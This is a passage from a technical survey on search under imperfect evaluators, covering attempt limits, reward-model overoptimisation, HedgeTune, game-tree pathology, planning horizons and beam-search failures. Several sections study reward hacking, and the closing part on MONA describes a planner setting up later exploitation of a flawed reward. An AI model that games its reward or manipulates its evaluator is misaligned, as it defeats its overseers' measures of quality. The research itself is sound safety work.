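If the harm from a wrong program is less than about 0.6 times the benefit of a correct one, further attempts are always worth making. If the harm equals the benefit, the system should stop after two attempts. It should stop after one if the harm is four times the benefit, and make no attempts if it is ten times. Stroebl and colleagues report that zero attempts is best at that last ratio for almost every model they tested.

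A limit on attempts therefore works as a crude test of difficulty. A system that could identify hard tasks in advance could do better by skipping them and searching without a limit on the easy ones, where 96% of passing programs are correct.

The best number of attempts depends on the model as well as on the cost of a wrong program. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of passing programs that were wrong rose steeply with further attempts. For the Code Llama models it rose slowly, so the best number of attempts was much higher when wrong programs cost little. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also did not measure what a wrong program costs in real applications, although the best number of attempts depends on it. Their tests were written by people and never rejected a correct program, whereas tests written by a language model probably would. The general argument seems solid,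 but the figure of "five or fewer" attempts comes from particular models writing short programs.

### A safe range for the number of attempts

When a plan controls a robot, the harm from a bad plan can be hard to quantify, and a designer may find it easier to say how much risk is tolerable. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) takes this approach. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and they sometimes generate plans that are physically impossible or never reach the goal.

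Soh and Lim consider a planner that proposes up to q plans, carries out the first one the evaluator accepts, and does nothing if it accepts none. The designer chooses two limits: α for the risk of accepting an invalid plan and β for the risk of finding nothing. Each attempt accepts an invalid plan with probability at most f, so over q attempts the risk is at most q × f. Each attempt also yields an accepted valid plan with probability a, so the risk of finding nothing is at most (1 − a)^q. Both risks stay within their limits if

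log β / log(1 − a) ≤ q ≤ α / f

Suppose the designer tolerates a 1% risk of an invalid plan and a 5% risk of finding nothing, with a false positive rate f = 0.001 and a = 0.3. The upper limit is 0.01/0.001 = 10 attempts. Eight attempts leave a 5.8% risk of finding nothing and nine leave 4.0%, so the lower limit is 9, and only 9 or 10 attempts meet both limits. If f is 0.002, the upper limit falls to 5, and no number of attempts meets both limits under this simple guarantee.

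The planner may still be safe at a budget the simple guarantee rules out, because that guarantee counts all q attempts even though the planner stops as soon as the evaluator accepts a plan. With a = 0.3, the planner makes at most 3.3 attempts on average, so even at f = 0.002 the risk of accepting an invalid plan is at most about 0.7%, however large q is. Soh and Lim also prove a sharper bound that counts only the attempts the planner reaches, and it certifies budgets that the simple one rules out.

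The simple bound is still useful because it does not require knowing a. The designer may have estimated a = 0.3 on ordinary tasks, but the robot may then meet a task for which the model cannot generate any valid plan. The planner will keep trying until it accepts an invalid plan or runs out of attempts, and each attempt adds to the risk. With f = 0.001, the risk is about 1% over ten attempts but 63% over a thousand. A cap on q limits this risk even when the precision measured on ordinary tasks no longer applies.

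The range closes quickly as plans get longer. If a plan is valid only when every step succeeds, and each step succeeds 90% of the time, the share of valid plans shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The next table uses the same two risk limits and assumes that the evaluator accepts every valid plan.

| Steps in the plan | Share of plans that are valid | Attempts needed | Highest false positive rate allowed |
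|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 7 | 0.0014 |
| 20 | 12% | 24 | 0.0004 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 580 | 0.00002 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 113,000 | 0.00000009 |

The sharper bound would allow false positive rates only two or three times as high. No realistic evaluator of robot plans is likely to meet the requirement in the last row, so sampling complete plans and checking each one is not workable for long tasks.

Soh and Lim recommend checking partial plans during the search and discarding whole families of bad ones at once, such as every plan that begins with a collision. If such a check removes half of the remaining invalid plans and no valid ones after each attempt, the 50-step task needs 10 attempts instead of 580, and a false positive rate of 0.001 is low enough. Soh and Lim derived these results mathematically and have not tested them on robots. They also assume that the final evaluator's false positive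 rate stays the same, but the invalid plans that survive the early checks may be the ones it is most likely to accept.

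## Evaluators that give scores: how true value rises and then falls

With a pass/fail evaluator, a longer search on a single task eventually stops helping, but it does not lower the chance of success. An evaluator that gives scores also ranks the plans that would have passed, so a longer search keeps replacing its choice with a higher-scoring plan. If most of the plans with the very highest scores are ones the evaluator has scored too high, each replacement is likely to make the choice worse.

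### Measuring true value with a "gold" model

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this carefully. The obstacle was the cost of human judgments, because the effects can be small and people would have to judge many answers at each strength of selection to detect them. The team therefore used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and had 6 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. The team defined an answer's true value as the gold model's score.

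The gold model scored pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher score was always labeled as better. The researchers kept 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as evaluators. The answers came from a 1.2-billion-parameter language model in the GPT-3 family that had already learned to follow instructions from human demonstrations.

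They then optimized for the evaluator's score using best-of-N and reinforcement learning. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the evaluator's score kept rising.

One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with an evaluator of 12 million parameters. From 10 answers, the evaluator chose a sponge, which has a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it chose a confused answer about a tornado, which raised the evaluator's score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. From 30,000, it chose a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold score for a single question jumps around like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions. The gold model also rates the pothole above the sponge, so it too is an imperfect judge of riddles.

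### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues describe the results with two formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the base distribution, and count the gold score from the average unselected answer. Then

best-of-N: true value = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true value = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the measurements. Roughly, α describes how much selection helps, and β describes how quickly the evaluator's errors reduce that gain.

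The researchers found both formulas by trying different shapes rather than deriving them from theory. They chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably wrong for very light training.

To find the peak for best-of-N, write the formula as αd − βd². Its slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at

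d = α/(2β), where true value = α²/(4β)

(A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the peak score, but it is the distance at which the score peaks.) At twice this distance, the chosen answer is no better on average than a single random draw.

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero at

d = e^(α/β − 1), where true value = β × e^(α/β − 1)

In this case the gain disappears at e times the peak distance, or about 2.7 times.

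For example, take best-of-N with α = 1 and β = 0.2. True value peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. For large N, the KL divergence is almost exactly log N − 1, so log N is 7.25 and N is about 1,400. Halving β moves the peak to d = 5, or 25 nats, which takes about 2 × 10¹¹ samples.

| Samples (N) | d | True value, β = 0.2 | True value, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
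| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| 2 × 10¹¹ | 5.0 | 0 | 2.50 |

Halving β doubles the peak value, from 1.25 to 2.50. No experimenter would draw 2 × 10¹¹ answers to one question, so with the better evaluator they would see only improvement, and a study that finds no fall in true value may have stopped too early.

The peak is also very flat. With β = 0.2, a hundred samples give 94% of the best attainable value with a fourteenth of the samples needed to reach the peak, and searching past the peak to 60,000 samples loses only 7%. In this example, finding the exact peak matters much less than having the better evaluator.

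Reinforcement learning is more sensitive because its peak depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5 with a value of 1.8. Cutting β by a fifth moves the peak to d = 8.4 and raises its value to 2.7. The same cut would increase both the position and the height of a best-of-N peak by only 25%.

### What moved the peak

Larger evaluators did better. With the training data held at 90,000 comparisons, α and β for best-of-N changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the evaluator's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, and only β changed. In both cases β fell as the evaluator grew. These trends make it possible to predict the height of the peak before training an evaluator, at least within the range tested.

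More training data also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, evaluators of every size were hardly better than chance. With more, they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Going through the same comparisons four times left the gold score unchanged, while using four times as many different comparisons raised it substantially.

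Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the missing formula with newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their evaluators have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the evaluators on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, drew up to 8,192 samples for each of 128 new prompts, and recorded each evaluator's highest gold score. This peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest evaluator, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. The same relationship held when a third of the comparisons had the wrong winner.

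The peak rises slowly with the number of comparisons. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it slightly less than going from 3,000 to 30,000. For the smallest evaluator, plain log M fitted almost as well (99.0%), so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow.

The size of the model that writes the answers made little difference, although Gao and colleagues expected a larger model to exploit the evaluator sooner. They compared models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the evaluator's score and the gold score was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are tiny by current standards.

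In reinforcement learning, developers often penalize the trained model in proportion to its KL divergence from the original, to keep the two close. In these experiments, the penalty did no more for the gold score than stopping training earlier would have, because the gold score depended only on how far the model had diverged. At the same divergence, the penalty raised the evaluator's score, so it widened the gap between that score and the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that other training settings might change these results.

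These experiments also suggest that the two search methods should not be compared by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning builds each step on the one before, so its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence can come from changes that affect neither the evaluator's score nor the gold score. The methods look much more alike when compared at equal evaluator scores. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the two scores, but it peaks at a higher gold score.

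Gao and colleagues suggest that part of the shortfall in α comes from the regressional kind of Goodhart's law, in which selecting for high scores also selects for lucky scoring errors, and that β comes mostly from the extremal kind. As an example of the extremal kind, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the evaluator rewards length. Strong selection then finds answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. This reading is plausible, but the experiments do not separate the two effects.

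If it is right, retraining the evaluator on fresh comparisons along the way should reduce the damage. Suppose the training covers the distance d in k equal stages, each with a new evaluator, and α and β stay the same. Each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k stages together give

true value = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain from retraining is therefore βd log k, which grows slowly with k. Retraining does not change the α term. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

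Two limits of the study probably make the results look better than they would with human judges. The gold model replaces human judgement, so the experiments cannot measure the harm from answers that only appear good to a human judge. The models were also too weak to manipulate an evaluator on purpose, and Gao and colleagues say their curves may not hold for models that can.

### When more selection must lower true value

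The curves describe what happened with particular reward models. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, ask under which conditions the fall has to come. They arrange all plans in order of score and let u be a plan's position, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Let r(u) be the average true value of plans at position u. Best-of-N picks position u with density N·u^(N−1), so

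expected true value = ∫ r(u) × N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

As N grows, the chosen plan comes from an ever narrower range at the top of the ranking. If r falls as u approaches 1, meaning that the highest-scoring plans are worse than those just below them, expected true value must eventually fall too. If r rises all the way to the top, expected true value never falls. This is the case with the independent normal errors discussed earlier, where a higher score always means a better plan on average. An imperfect evaluator therefore leads to an eventual decline only if its errors reverse the ranking at the top.

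One of their examples has r(u) proportional to u¹²(1 − u). True value rises until about the 92nd percentile of scores, then falls to zero at the top. If the curve is scaled to peak at 1, a single draw has an average true value of 0.19. The average is 0.68 for the highest-scoring of 12 draws, 0.27 for the highest-scoring of 100, and only 0.03 for the highest-scoring of 1,000. Searching too far loses much more value here than with the flat curve in the previous table.

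Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four patterns. True value can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They prove that any bounded true value has at most one turning point, so no other pattern is possible.

That claim is too strong, because expected true value can change direction more than once. Suppose r(u) = u − 1.6807u² + 0.8248u³, which stays between 0 and 1. Expected true value then rises until N = 2, falls until N = 20 and rises again, although the changes are small. The proof goes wrong by applying a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with N.

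The conclusion does hold when r turns only once, for instance when it climbs to a single peak and then declines. Integrating by parts shows why. The rate at which expected true value changes with N is

∫ r′(u) × u^N × |log u| du

where r′ is the slope of r. Raising N shifts the weight towards the top of the ranking. If r′ is positive up to some point and negative beyond it, the negative part can only gain weight relative to the positive part, so the integral changes sign at most once. This matters in practice because a method that looks for "the" turning point may stop at a minor one if there are several.

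### HedgeTune and Best-of-Poisson

*HedgeTune* is the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose for finding the turning point. It needs a sample of answers from the base distribution, each with both a score and a true value. It converts the scores to positions u, which gives an estimate of r(u), and then solves for the N at which expected true value stops changing:

∫ r(u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1) du = 0

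The factor 1 + N log u is positive for roughly the top 1/N of the ranking and negative below it. The solution to the equation is therefore the N at which the benefit of favouring that top portion equals the loss from neglecting the rest. HedgeTune finds it with a standard root-finding routine and rounds the result to a whole number.

The true values take the most work to obtain. They can come from people, from a stronger language model acting as judge, or from a reward model that needs too much compute for everyday use. A designer has to collect them only once. The method does not require access to the language model's probabilities, but it does require knowing r(u) near u = 1. Whether 1,000 samples are too many depends mainly on the top 0.1% of plans, and a labelled set of 10,000 contains only ten of those. The labelled prompts also have to resemble the ones the system will receive later.

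Khalaf and colleagues tested the approach in two settings. In one, they generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and planted a fault in the evaluator by reversing its ranking at the top. HedgeTune found the peak in true value for each size of fault they tried. When the fault affected only the top 5% of answers, plain best-of-N began to do worse at around 50 samples. A softer rule, which picks among the samples at random but favours high scores, then gave about 10% more true value when well tuned. Because the researchers planted the fault, the experiment shows that the mathematics works but not how often such faults occur.

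The other setting used reward models whose errors came from training. A gold model trained on human preferences labelled between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, and small evaluators with 44 million parameters were trained on these labels. For half of the evaluators, a quarter of the labels were flipped. The researchers then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.

With some evaluators, true value rose and then fell, a pattern that was more pronounced with flipped labels and with less training data. In these cases an intermediate number of samples gave the highest true value, and Khalaf and colleagues note that an ordinary search over settings can find a good one. With other evaluators true value fell from the start, so the best choice was to generate one answer and use it. In a few cases true value declined or stayed level and then rose again at high N, which Khalaf and colleagues report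 without explaining. A designer who stopped at the first sign of decline would have missed that recovery. HedgeTune cannot raise the peak, whose height depends on the evaluator's quality. At best, it prevents the loss from sampling past the peak.

The same paper introduces *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws a random number of samples and keeps the one with the highest score. The number of samples is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. Unlike N, which must be a whole number, μ can take any positive value, so a designer can adjust the strength of selection in small steps.

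Best-of-Poisson's main attraction is theoretical. For a given KL divergence, reweighting every plan by e^(λ × score), where λ sets the strength of selection, gives the highest possible average score. A language model cannot sample from this reweighted distribution directly, because that would require summing over every possible continuation of a text. With scores expressed as positions between 0 and 1, Best-of-Poisson reaches the same average score with at most 0.007 nats of extra divergence, so it can approximate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty without any training. However, it is near-optimal only in terms of the score, and in the experiments it overoptimised just as best-of-N did.

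### How general the fall is

In most of these experiments, another reward model defines true value. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead tests mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. A variant that marks down unusual-looking answers kept improving over the same range, so the decline depended on the selection rule, not on the problems.

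In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) explain when to expect each outcome on such problems. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong one. With few samples, this depends largely on the average scores of the correct and wrong answers, while with many it depends on which group has more extreme scores.

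Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers are both normally distributed, and correct answers have the higher average. If wrong answers have the larger spread, accuracy rises and then falls. If the spreads are equal, accuracy never falls and approaches 100%, though much more slowly than coverage does.

In an invented example, half of all answers are correct. Correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5. Of the answers scoring above 1, 66% are correct, but the share falls to 50% above 3 and 7% above 5. Both score distributions have light tails, yet a search over enough answers will nearly always pick a wrong one.

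Yano and colleagues estimate where wrong answers catch up:

N = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

In the example this gives e², or about 7 samples. It is described as a rough scale, and here it is too low. The two groups are equal at a score of 3. Only one answer in 44 scores higher than that, so the crossing comes after several dozen samples.

Unlike HedgeTune, the stopping rule based on this estimate needs no labels. It fits two overlapping normal curves to the scores, treats the one with the higher average as the scores of correct answers, and stops sampling once N reaches the estimated crossing. If the evaluator scores wrong answers higher on average, the rule treats them as correct. The estimated crossing is also very sensitive to the curves' spreads. Reducing the wrong answers' standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.25 raises it from 7 samples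 to about 3,000.

Aouad and colleagues show that too little training data need not cause a fall at all. In their mathematical model, true values are normally distributed and independent, with standard deviation σ. The evaluator's only source of information is M comparisons, and a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to any given prompt. Whatever the selection method, the average gain over the base distribution is at most

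σ × √(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first term in the braces limits what any selection can achieve at a given divergence. The second term applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The data contain no information about the value of any other answer, so selection can do no better than roughly the best of the 2pM relevant ones.

They also prove that, with suitably chosen comparisons, an evaluator can come within a constant factor of this ceiling no matter how hard the search selects. The evaluator scores each answer by its expected true value given the comparisons, like the revised estimates that Smith and Winkler recommend. True value then levels off once the data are exhausted instead of falling. For a reward model trained in the usual way, which has no such guarantee, Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL divergence grow only as fast as log(pM). Since the divergence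 of best-of-N grows with log N, this means increasing the number of samples roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

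## Looking further ahead with an imperfect evaluator

A system can spend its search budget on more candidates or on looking further ahead along each one before judging it. A chess program that looks six moves ahead evaluates the positions it could reach by then. Those positions are closer to the end of the game, so they should be easier to judge. However, there are many more of them than at a shallower depth, and the program's choice depends on all those judgements.

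### Game trees in which deeper search chooses worse moves

Game programs traditionally choose moves by *minimax*. The program evaluates every position it can reach in a given number of moves, counting each player's turn as one move. It then works backwards, assuming that it will always pick the best move for itself and that its opponent will pick the move that is worst for the program.

Searching deeper with minimax can lead to worse decisions, an effect researchers call *game-tree pathology*. Programmers had taken it for granted that deeper search plays better, but Nau proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980) that there are infinitely many game trees in which it makes the decision "more and more random". Donald Beal reported at about the same time that minimax can amplify an evaluator's errors.

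In a small invented game tree, a program can play move A, which wins against any defence, or move B, which loses against the right reply. Its evaluator labels each position a win or a loss for the program and is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position. If the program evaluates only the positions right after A and B, and tosses a coin when the two labels match, it picks A 90% of the time.

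Now let it look one move further. The opponent has two replies to each move. Both replies to A leave the program winning, because otherwise A would not be a winning move. One reply to B leaves the program losing, and the other is a blunder that gives the win back. Minimax counts a move as a win only if the evaluator labels both replies as wins:

- For A, this takes two correct labels, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
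- For B, it takes one wrong label and one correct one, with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

The program therefore picks A with probability ½ + (0.81 − 0.09)/2 = 86%. With the extra move of lookahead, the program scores the good move correctly only if the evaluator labels two positions correctly.

The middle column of the table continues this tree, with two moves in every position. A player who is winning always has one move that keeps the win and one that loses it. In the right-hand column, the first move decides the game, so every position after A is a win for the program and every position after B is a loss.

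| Moves ahead | Picks A when only one move keeps a win | Picks A when every later move keeps the win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 86% | 90% |
| 3 | 83% | 97% |
| 4 | 77% | 96% |
| 6 | 67% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 53% | over 99.9% |

The same evaluator, with the same error rate, makes deep search nearly useless in one tree and nearly perfect in the other.

### Why chess programs escape

In the right-hand column, all the positions after a move have the same value, so the search in effect gets many estimates of that value, and no single wrong label determines the result. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) describes this dependence between nearby positions as the most common explanation of why real games avoid the pathology. For example, a chess player who is a rook ahead is usually still a rook ahead a few moves later. Luštrek, Gams and Bratko (2007), in *Zakaj preiskovati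 globlje?* ("Why search deeper?"), attribute the benefit to the interaction between sibling positions, which makes the error of their minimum or maximum smaller than the error of the individual estimates.

Evaluators also tend to become more accurate near the end of a game. Even in the tree of the middle column, looking two moves ahead beats looking one move ahead if the error rate at the second move drops from 10% to below 7%. A search that reaches checkmate needs no estimate there. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson tested a related idea by running a game program with two evaluators. Minimax was pathological with the evaluator that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not with the one that recognised wins at various levels.

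Chess is not entirely safe, though. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) measured how many of the available moves change who is winning, using deep searches by the chess engine Stockfish as a stand-in for the truth. In 40–50% of the sampled positions, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed who was winning. Later in the game, most positions were ones where either nearly all or almost none of the alternatives did, so chess contains stretches that resemble each column of the table.

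An evaluator with more distinct scores helps in the stretches where looking further ahead risks worse choices. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan, *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) traced this pathology to three factors: many moves per position, little similarity between nearby positions, and an evaluator with few distinct scores. The invented evaluator has only two scores, whereas a chess program can distinguish a slight advantage from a crushing one. The 2010 analysis still found pathology in some parts of chess and in some variants of the board game kalah.

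Modern programs often use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores promising moves more heavily and averages the results below each move. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that this too can be pathological, even with a perfect evaluator. In the tree of the middle column, two moves into the search, the program is winning in all positions if it plays A and in half of them if it plays B. Six moves in, the shares are 69% and 66%, so averaging over deep positions hardly distinguishes the moves. The theorem assumes a search that spreads its effort almost evenly, with an exploration setting of at least 330 for a budget of 100 positions, far above ordinary values. It therefore shows only that the pathology is possible, although Nguyen and Ramanujan also found it in experiments on a range of artificial games.

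*Thinking Too Much* describes the pathology as a practical problem in route finding, where there is no opponent. Researchers disagree about which evaluators prevent it. One analysis of small artificial trees favoured estimates that never overstate the remaining distance, while experiments on the eight-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, favoured estimates that overstate it.

### How far ahead to plan with an inaccurate model

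In a board game, the program knows exactly where each move leads, so errors come only from the evaluator. A delivery company planning its stock must also predict the effects of its actions, using a model estimated from limited data. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) examines how far ahead such a planner should look.

They study Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states, chooses an action in each, and collects rewards. A reward t steps away has weight γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which serves as the length of the planning horizon. The horizon is 100 steps when γ = 0.99 and 10 steps when γ = 0.9.

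The problem itself fixes one discount factor, γ_eval, for judging results. The planner may use a smaller one, γ, when it chooses its policy, meaning its rule for which action to take in each state. Suppose the planner knows the rewards and has observed n outcomes of every action in every state. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

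R × (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √( log(2·S·A·Π/δ) / (2n) )

where R is the largest reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at the planner's discount factor under some model of the transitions.

Writing the bound in terms of horizons makes it easier to read. Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the planner's horizon, H_eval the true one, and ε the square root. In units of the largest reward, the bound becomes

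(H_eval − H) + 2H²ε

The term in brackets is the loss from not looking far enough ahead, and it vanishes when the planner looks as far ahead as the goal requires. The other term is the loss from relying on the model. It grows with the square of the horizon because the planner relies on a prediction at each of about H steps, and each wrong prediction can distort the estimated reward for up to H steps.

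If we treat ε as constant, the bound is lowest at H = 1/(4ε). Since ε is proportional to 1/√n, four times as much data halves ε and justifies looking twice as far ahead. The next table assumes a true horizon of 100 steps.

| Planning horizon | Cost of short-sightedness | Cost of model error, ε = 0.01 | Total | Total, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 2 | 92 | 91 |
| 25 | 75 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 81 |
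| 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| 100 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 100 |

The bound is also loose in this example. No policy can lose more than 100 here, so a guarantee that the loss is at most 87.5 rules out little. With ten states, two actions and 95% confidence, reaching even ε = 0.01 takes about 68,000 observations of each action in each state. The bound explains the direction of the trade-off, but a designer cannot use it to pick a horizon.

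Jiang and colleagues interpret the effect as overfitting. With a horizon of one step, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so normally only one policy can be optimal, whatever the model predicts. With a long horizon, almost any policy can be optimal under some model. For ten states and two actions, the number of policies that can be optimal rises from 1 to at least 256 of 1,024. Lengthening the horizon therefore resembles adding candidates to a best-of-N search, since it increases the number of policies that could be selected because of errors in the model.

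They tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated problems of that size, with a true discount factor of 0.99. The planner learned its model from 5 to 50 short sequences of random actions. Loss fell and then rose as the planning horizon grew, and in almost all the problems the best horizon lengthened with more data. On average, the best discount factor stayed below about 0.65, which corresponds to a horizon of less than three steps. These random problems probably exaggerate the advantage of short horizons, since an action's effects soon disappear in the random movement between states.

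The same pattern appeared when the model was exact but the planner could only sample from it. On RockSample, a simulated task of collecting rocks of unknown quality, Monte Carlo tree search earned the most reward at an intermediate search depth. The best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing the horizon by building the model from part of the data and testing each horizon against a second model built from the rest. In their experiments, this came close to the best fixed horizon at every amount of data. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) instead vary the horizon by situation. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they train a system to estimate how quickly its model's errors build up around each state, and it plans further ahead where they build up slowly. They report much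 more efficient learning than with methods that always or never rely on the model.

Planning with recent world models, neural networks that predict the effects of actions, also has a best horizon. On all four control tasks in *HaM-World* (2026), a planner that replanned after every step did best when it looked 6 to 14 steps ahead. At 20 steps, it scored 9% to 86% lower on three of the four tasks than at its usual horizon, and planning took more than three times as long.

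A model with more accurate predictions can be worse for long plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three trained versions of one world model on a navigation task. The version with the smallest one-step prediction error was the worst of the three for distant goals. One suggested reason is that sharper predictions lead the planner to commit to extreme actions, but the versions also differed in how many past observations they used, so a comparison of only three cannot settle the cause. Accuracy one step ahead is not a reliable substitute for testing the planner at the horizon it will use.

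### When exact search returned an empty translation

Machine translation in the 2010s provided unusually clear measurements of search that was too extensive for the quality of its evaluator. A translation model writes one word at a time and gives each possible next word a probability. The score of a whole translation is the product of its words' probabilities. There are far too many possible translations to score them all, so programs used *beam search*, which keeps only a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step. A beam of 10 keeps ten.

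A wider beam finds higher-scoring translations, but they aren't always better. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports an English-to-German test in which quality peaked at a beam of 10 and declined at wider beams because the translations became too short.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) removed all limits on the search in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. Adding a word can only lower a translation's score, so a program can safely abandon any partial translation that scores below the best complete one found so far. This made exact search feasible, though slow, and they ran it on 2,169 English sentences. They measured quality by BLEU, which counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a human one.

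| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the top-scoring translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One beginning at a time | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The model scored an empty translation highest for more than half of the sentences. This can happen because a translation's score is the product of its probabilities at each step. A good 20-word translation with a probability of 0.8 at each word scores 0.8^20, or about 0.012, which is less than the 0.02 an empty translation might score. For source sentences longer than 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), the top-scoring translation was almost always empty. Beam search rarely returns the empty translation, because at the first step many opening words are more probable than stopping.

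Forbidding very short translations did not solve the problem, because many of the translations exact search then chose were still far too short. When Stahlberg and Byrne forced exact search to produce translations of the same length as beam search, it scored 37.0, the same as beam search on those sentences. Dividing the model's score by the length of the translation also prevented the collapse. Exact search then scored 36.4, slightly above beam search with the same correction (36.3) but below ordinary beam search (37.0).

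So nearly all the damage came from one systematic error, the preference for short translations. Once that was under control, a perfect search neither helped nor hurt. Stahlberg and Byrne are more pessimistic about the same results, concluding that the corrections hide a basic failure to check that the translation covers the meaning of the source.

Later work treated the finding mainly as a warning about measurement. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) argues that the usual tests measure the model and the search together, so a weak search can hide serious faults in the model. It proposes measuring the model's errors separately by using an exact search to find its top-ranked translations. The numbers come from systems that are long out of date, but the same separation is useful for any planner, because results that get worse as the search improves suggest a problem with the evaluator.

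### How much search world-model planners need

A world-model planner may also search far more than it needs to at a fixed horizon. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied planners that control simulated robots from camera images in *How Much Planning Is Enough?* Most of these planners generate 300 action sequences, score them by the outcome that the world model predicts, and then generate another 300 similar to the best ones. They do this for 30 rounds, scoring 9,000 sequences for each plan.

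To find a smaller budget that works as well, Li and colleagues start with a small one and run it and the full budget on the same test episodes. They accept the small budget once they estimate a 95% probability that it lowers the success rate by at most two percentage points. Otherwise they collect more episodes or try a larger budget. They then check the chosen budget on 100 new episodes.

Across 16 combinations of planner and task, the chosen budgets averaged 30% of the full one, ranging from 3.3% to 80%. On the new episodes, the success rate was higher than with the full budget in eight combinations, equal in four and lower in four, by at most six points. Most of these differences are small enough to be chance, but on a target-reaching task, the planner INTACT succeeded in 100% of episodes with 3.3% of the budget, compared with 85% with the full budget. INTACT starts its search from a trained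 network's suggestion, so a short search may stay close to a good suggestion that a long search would move away from.

The study shows that much of the search was unnecessary, but not that it was harmful. When pushing a T-shaped block, INTACT succeeded 96% of the time with either 8 or 30 rounds of refinement, although its first actions differed in every episode. The acceptance test is also less certain than 95% suggests. In one run it accepted a budget after 20 episodes, but the estimated probability fell to 51% with all 100 episodes.

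### Leaving foresight to an overseer

Even a planner with an accurate model and plenty of data can have a reason to look less far ahead. If its reward is slightly wrong, a long horizon lets it act now to set up a way of exploiting the error later. To address this, *MONA* proposes a training method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The method applies to reinforcement learning, where training determines how far ahead an agent considers rewards when choosing actions.

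Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected sum of later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with a judgement:

reward now + overseer's approval

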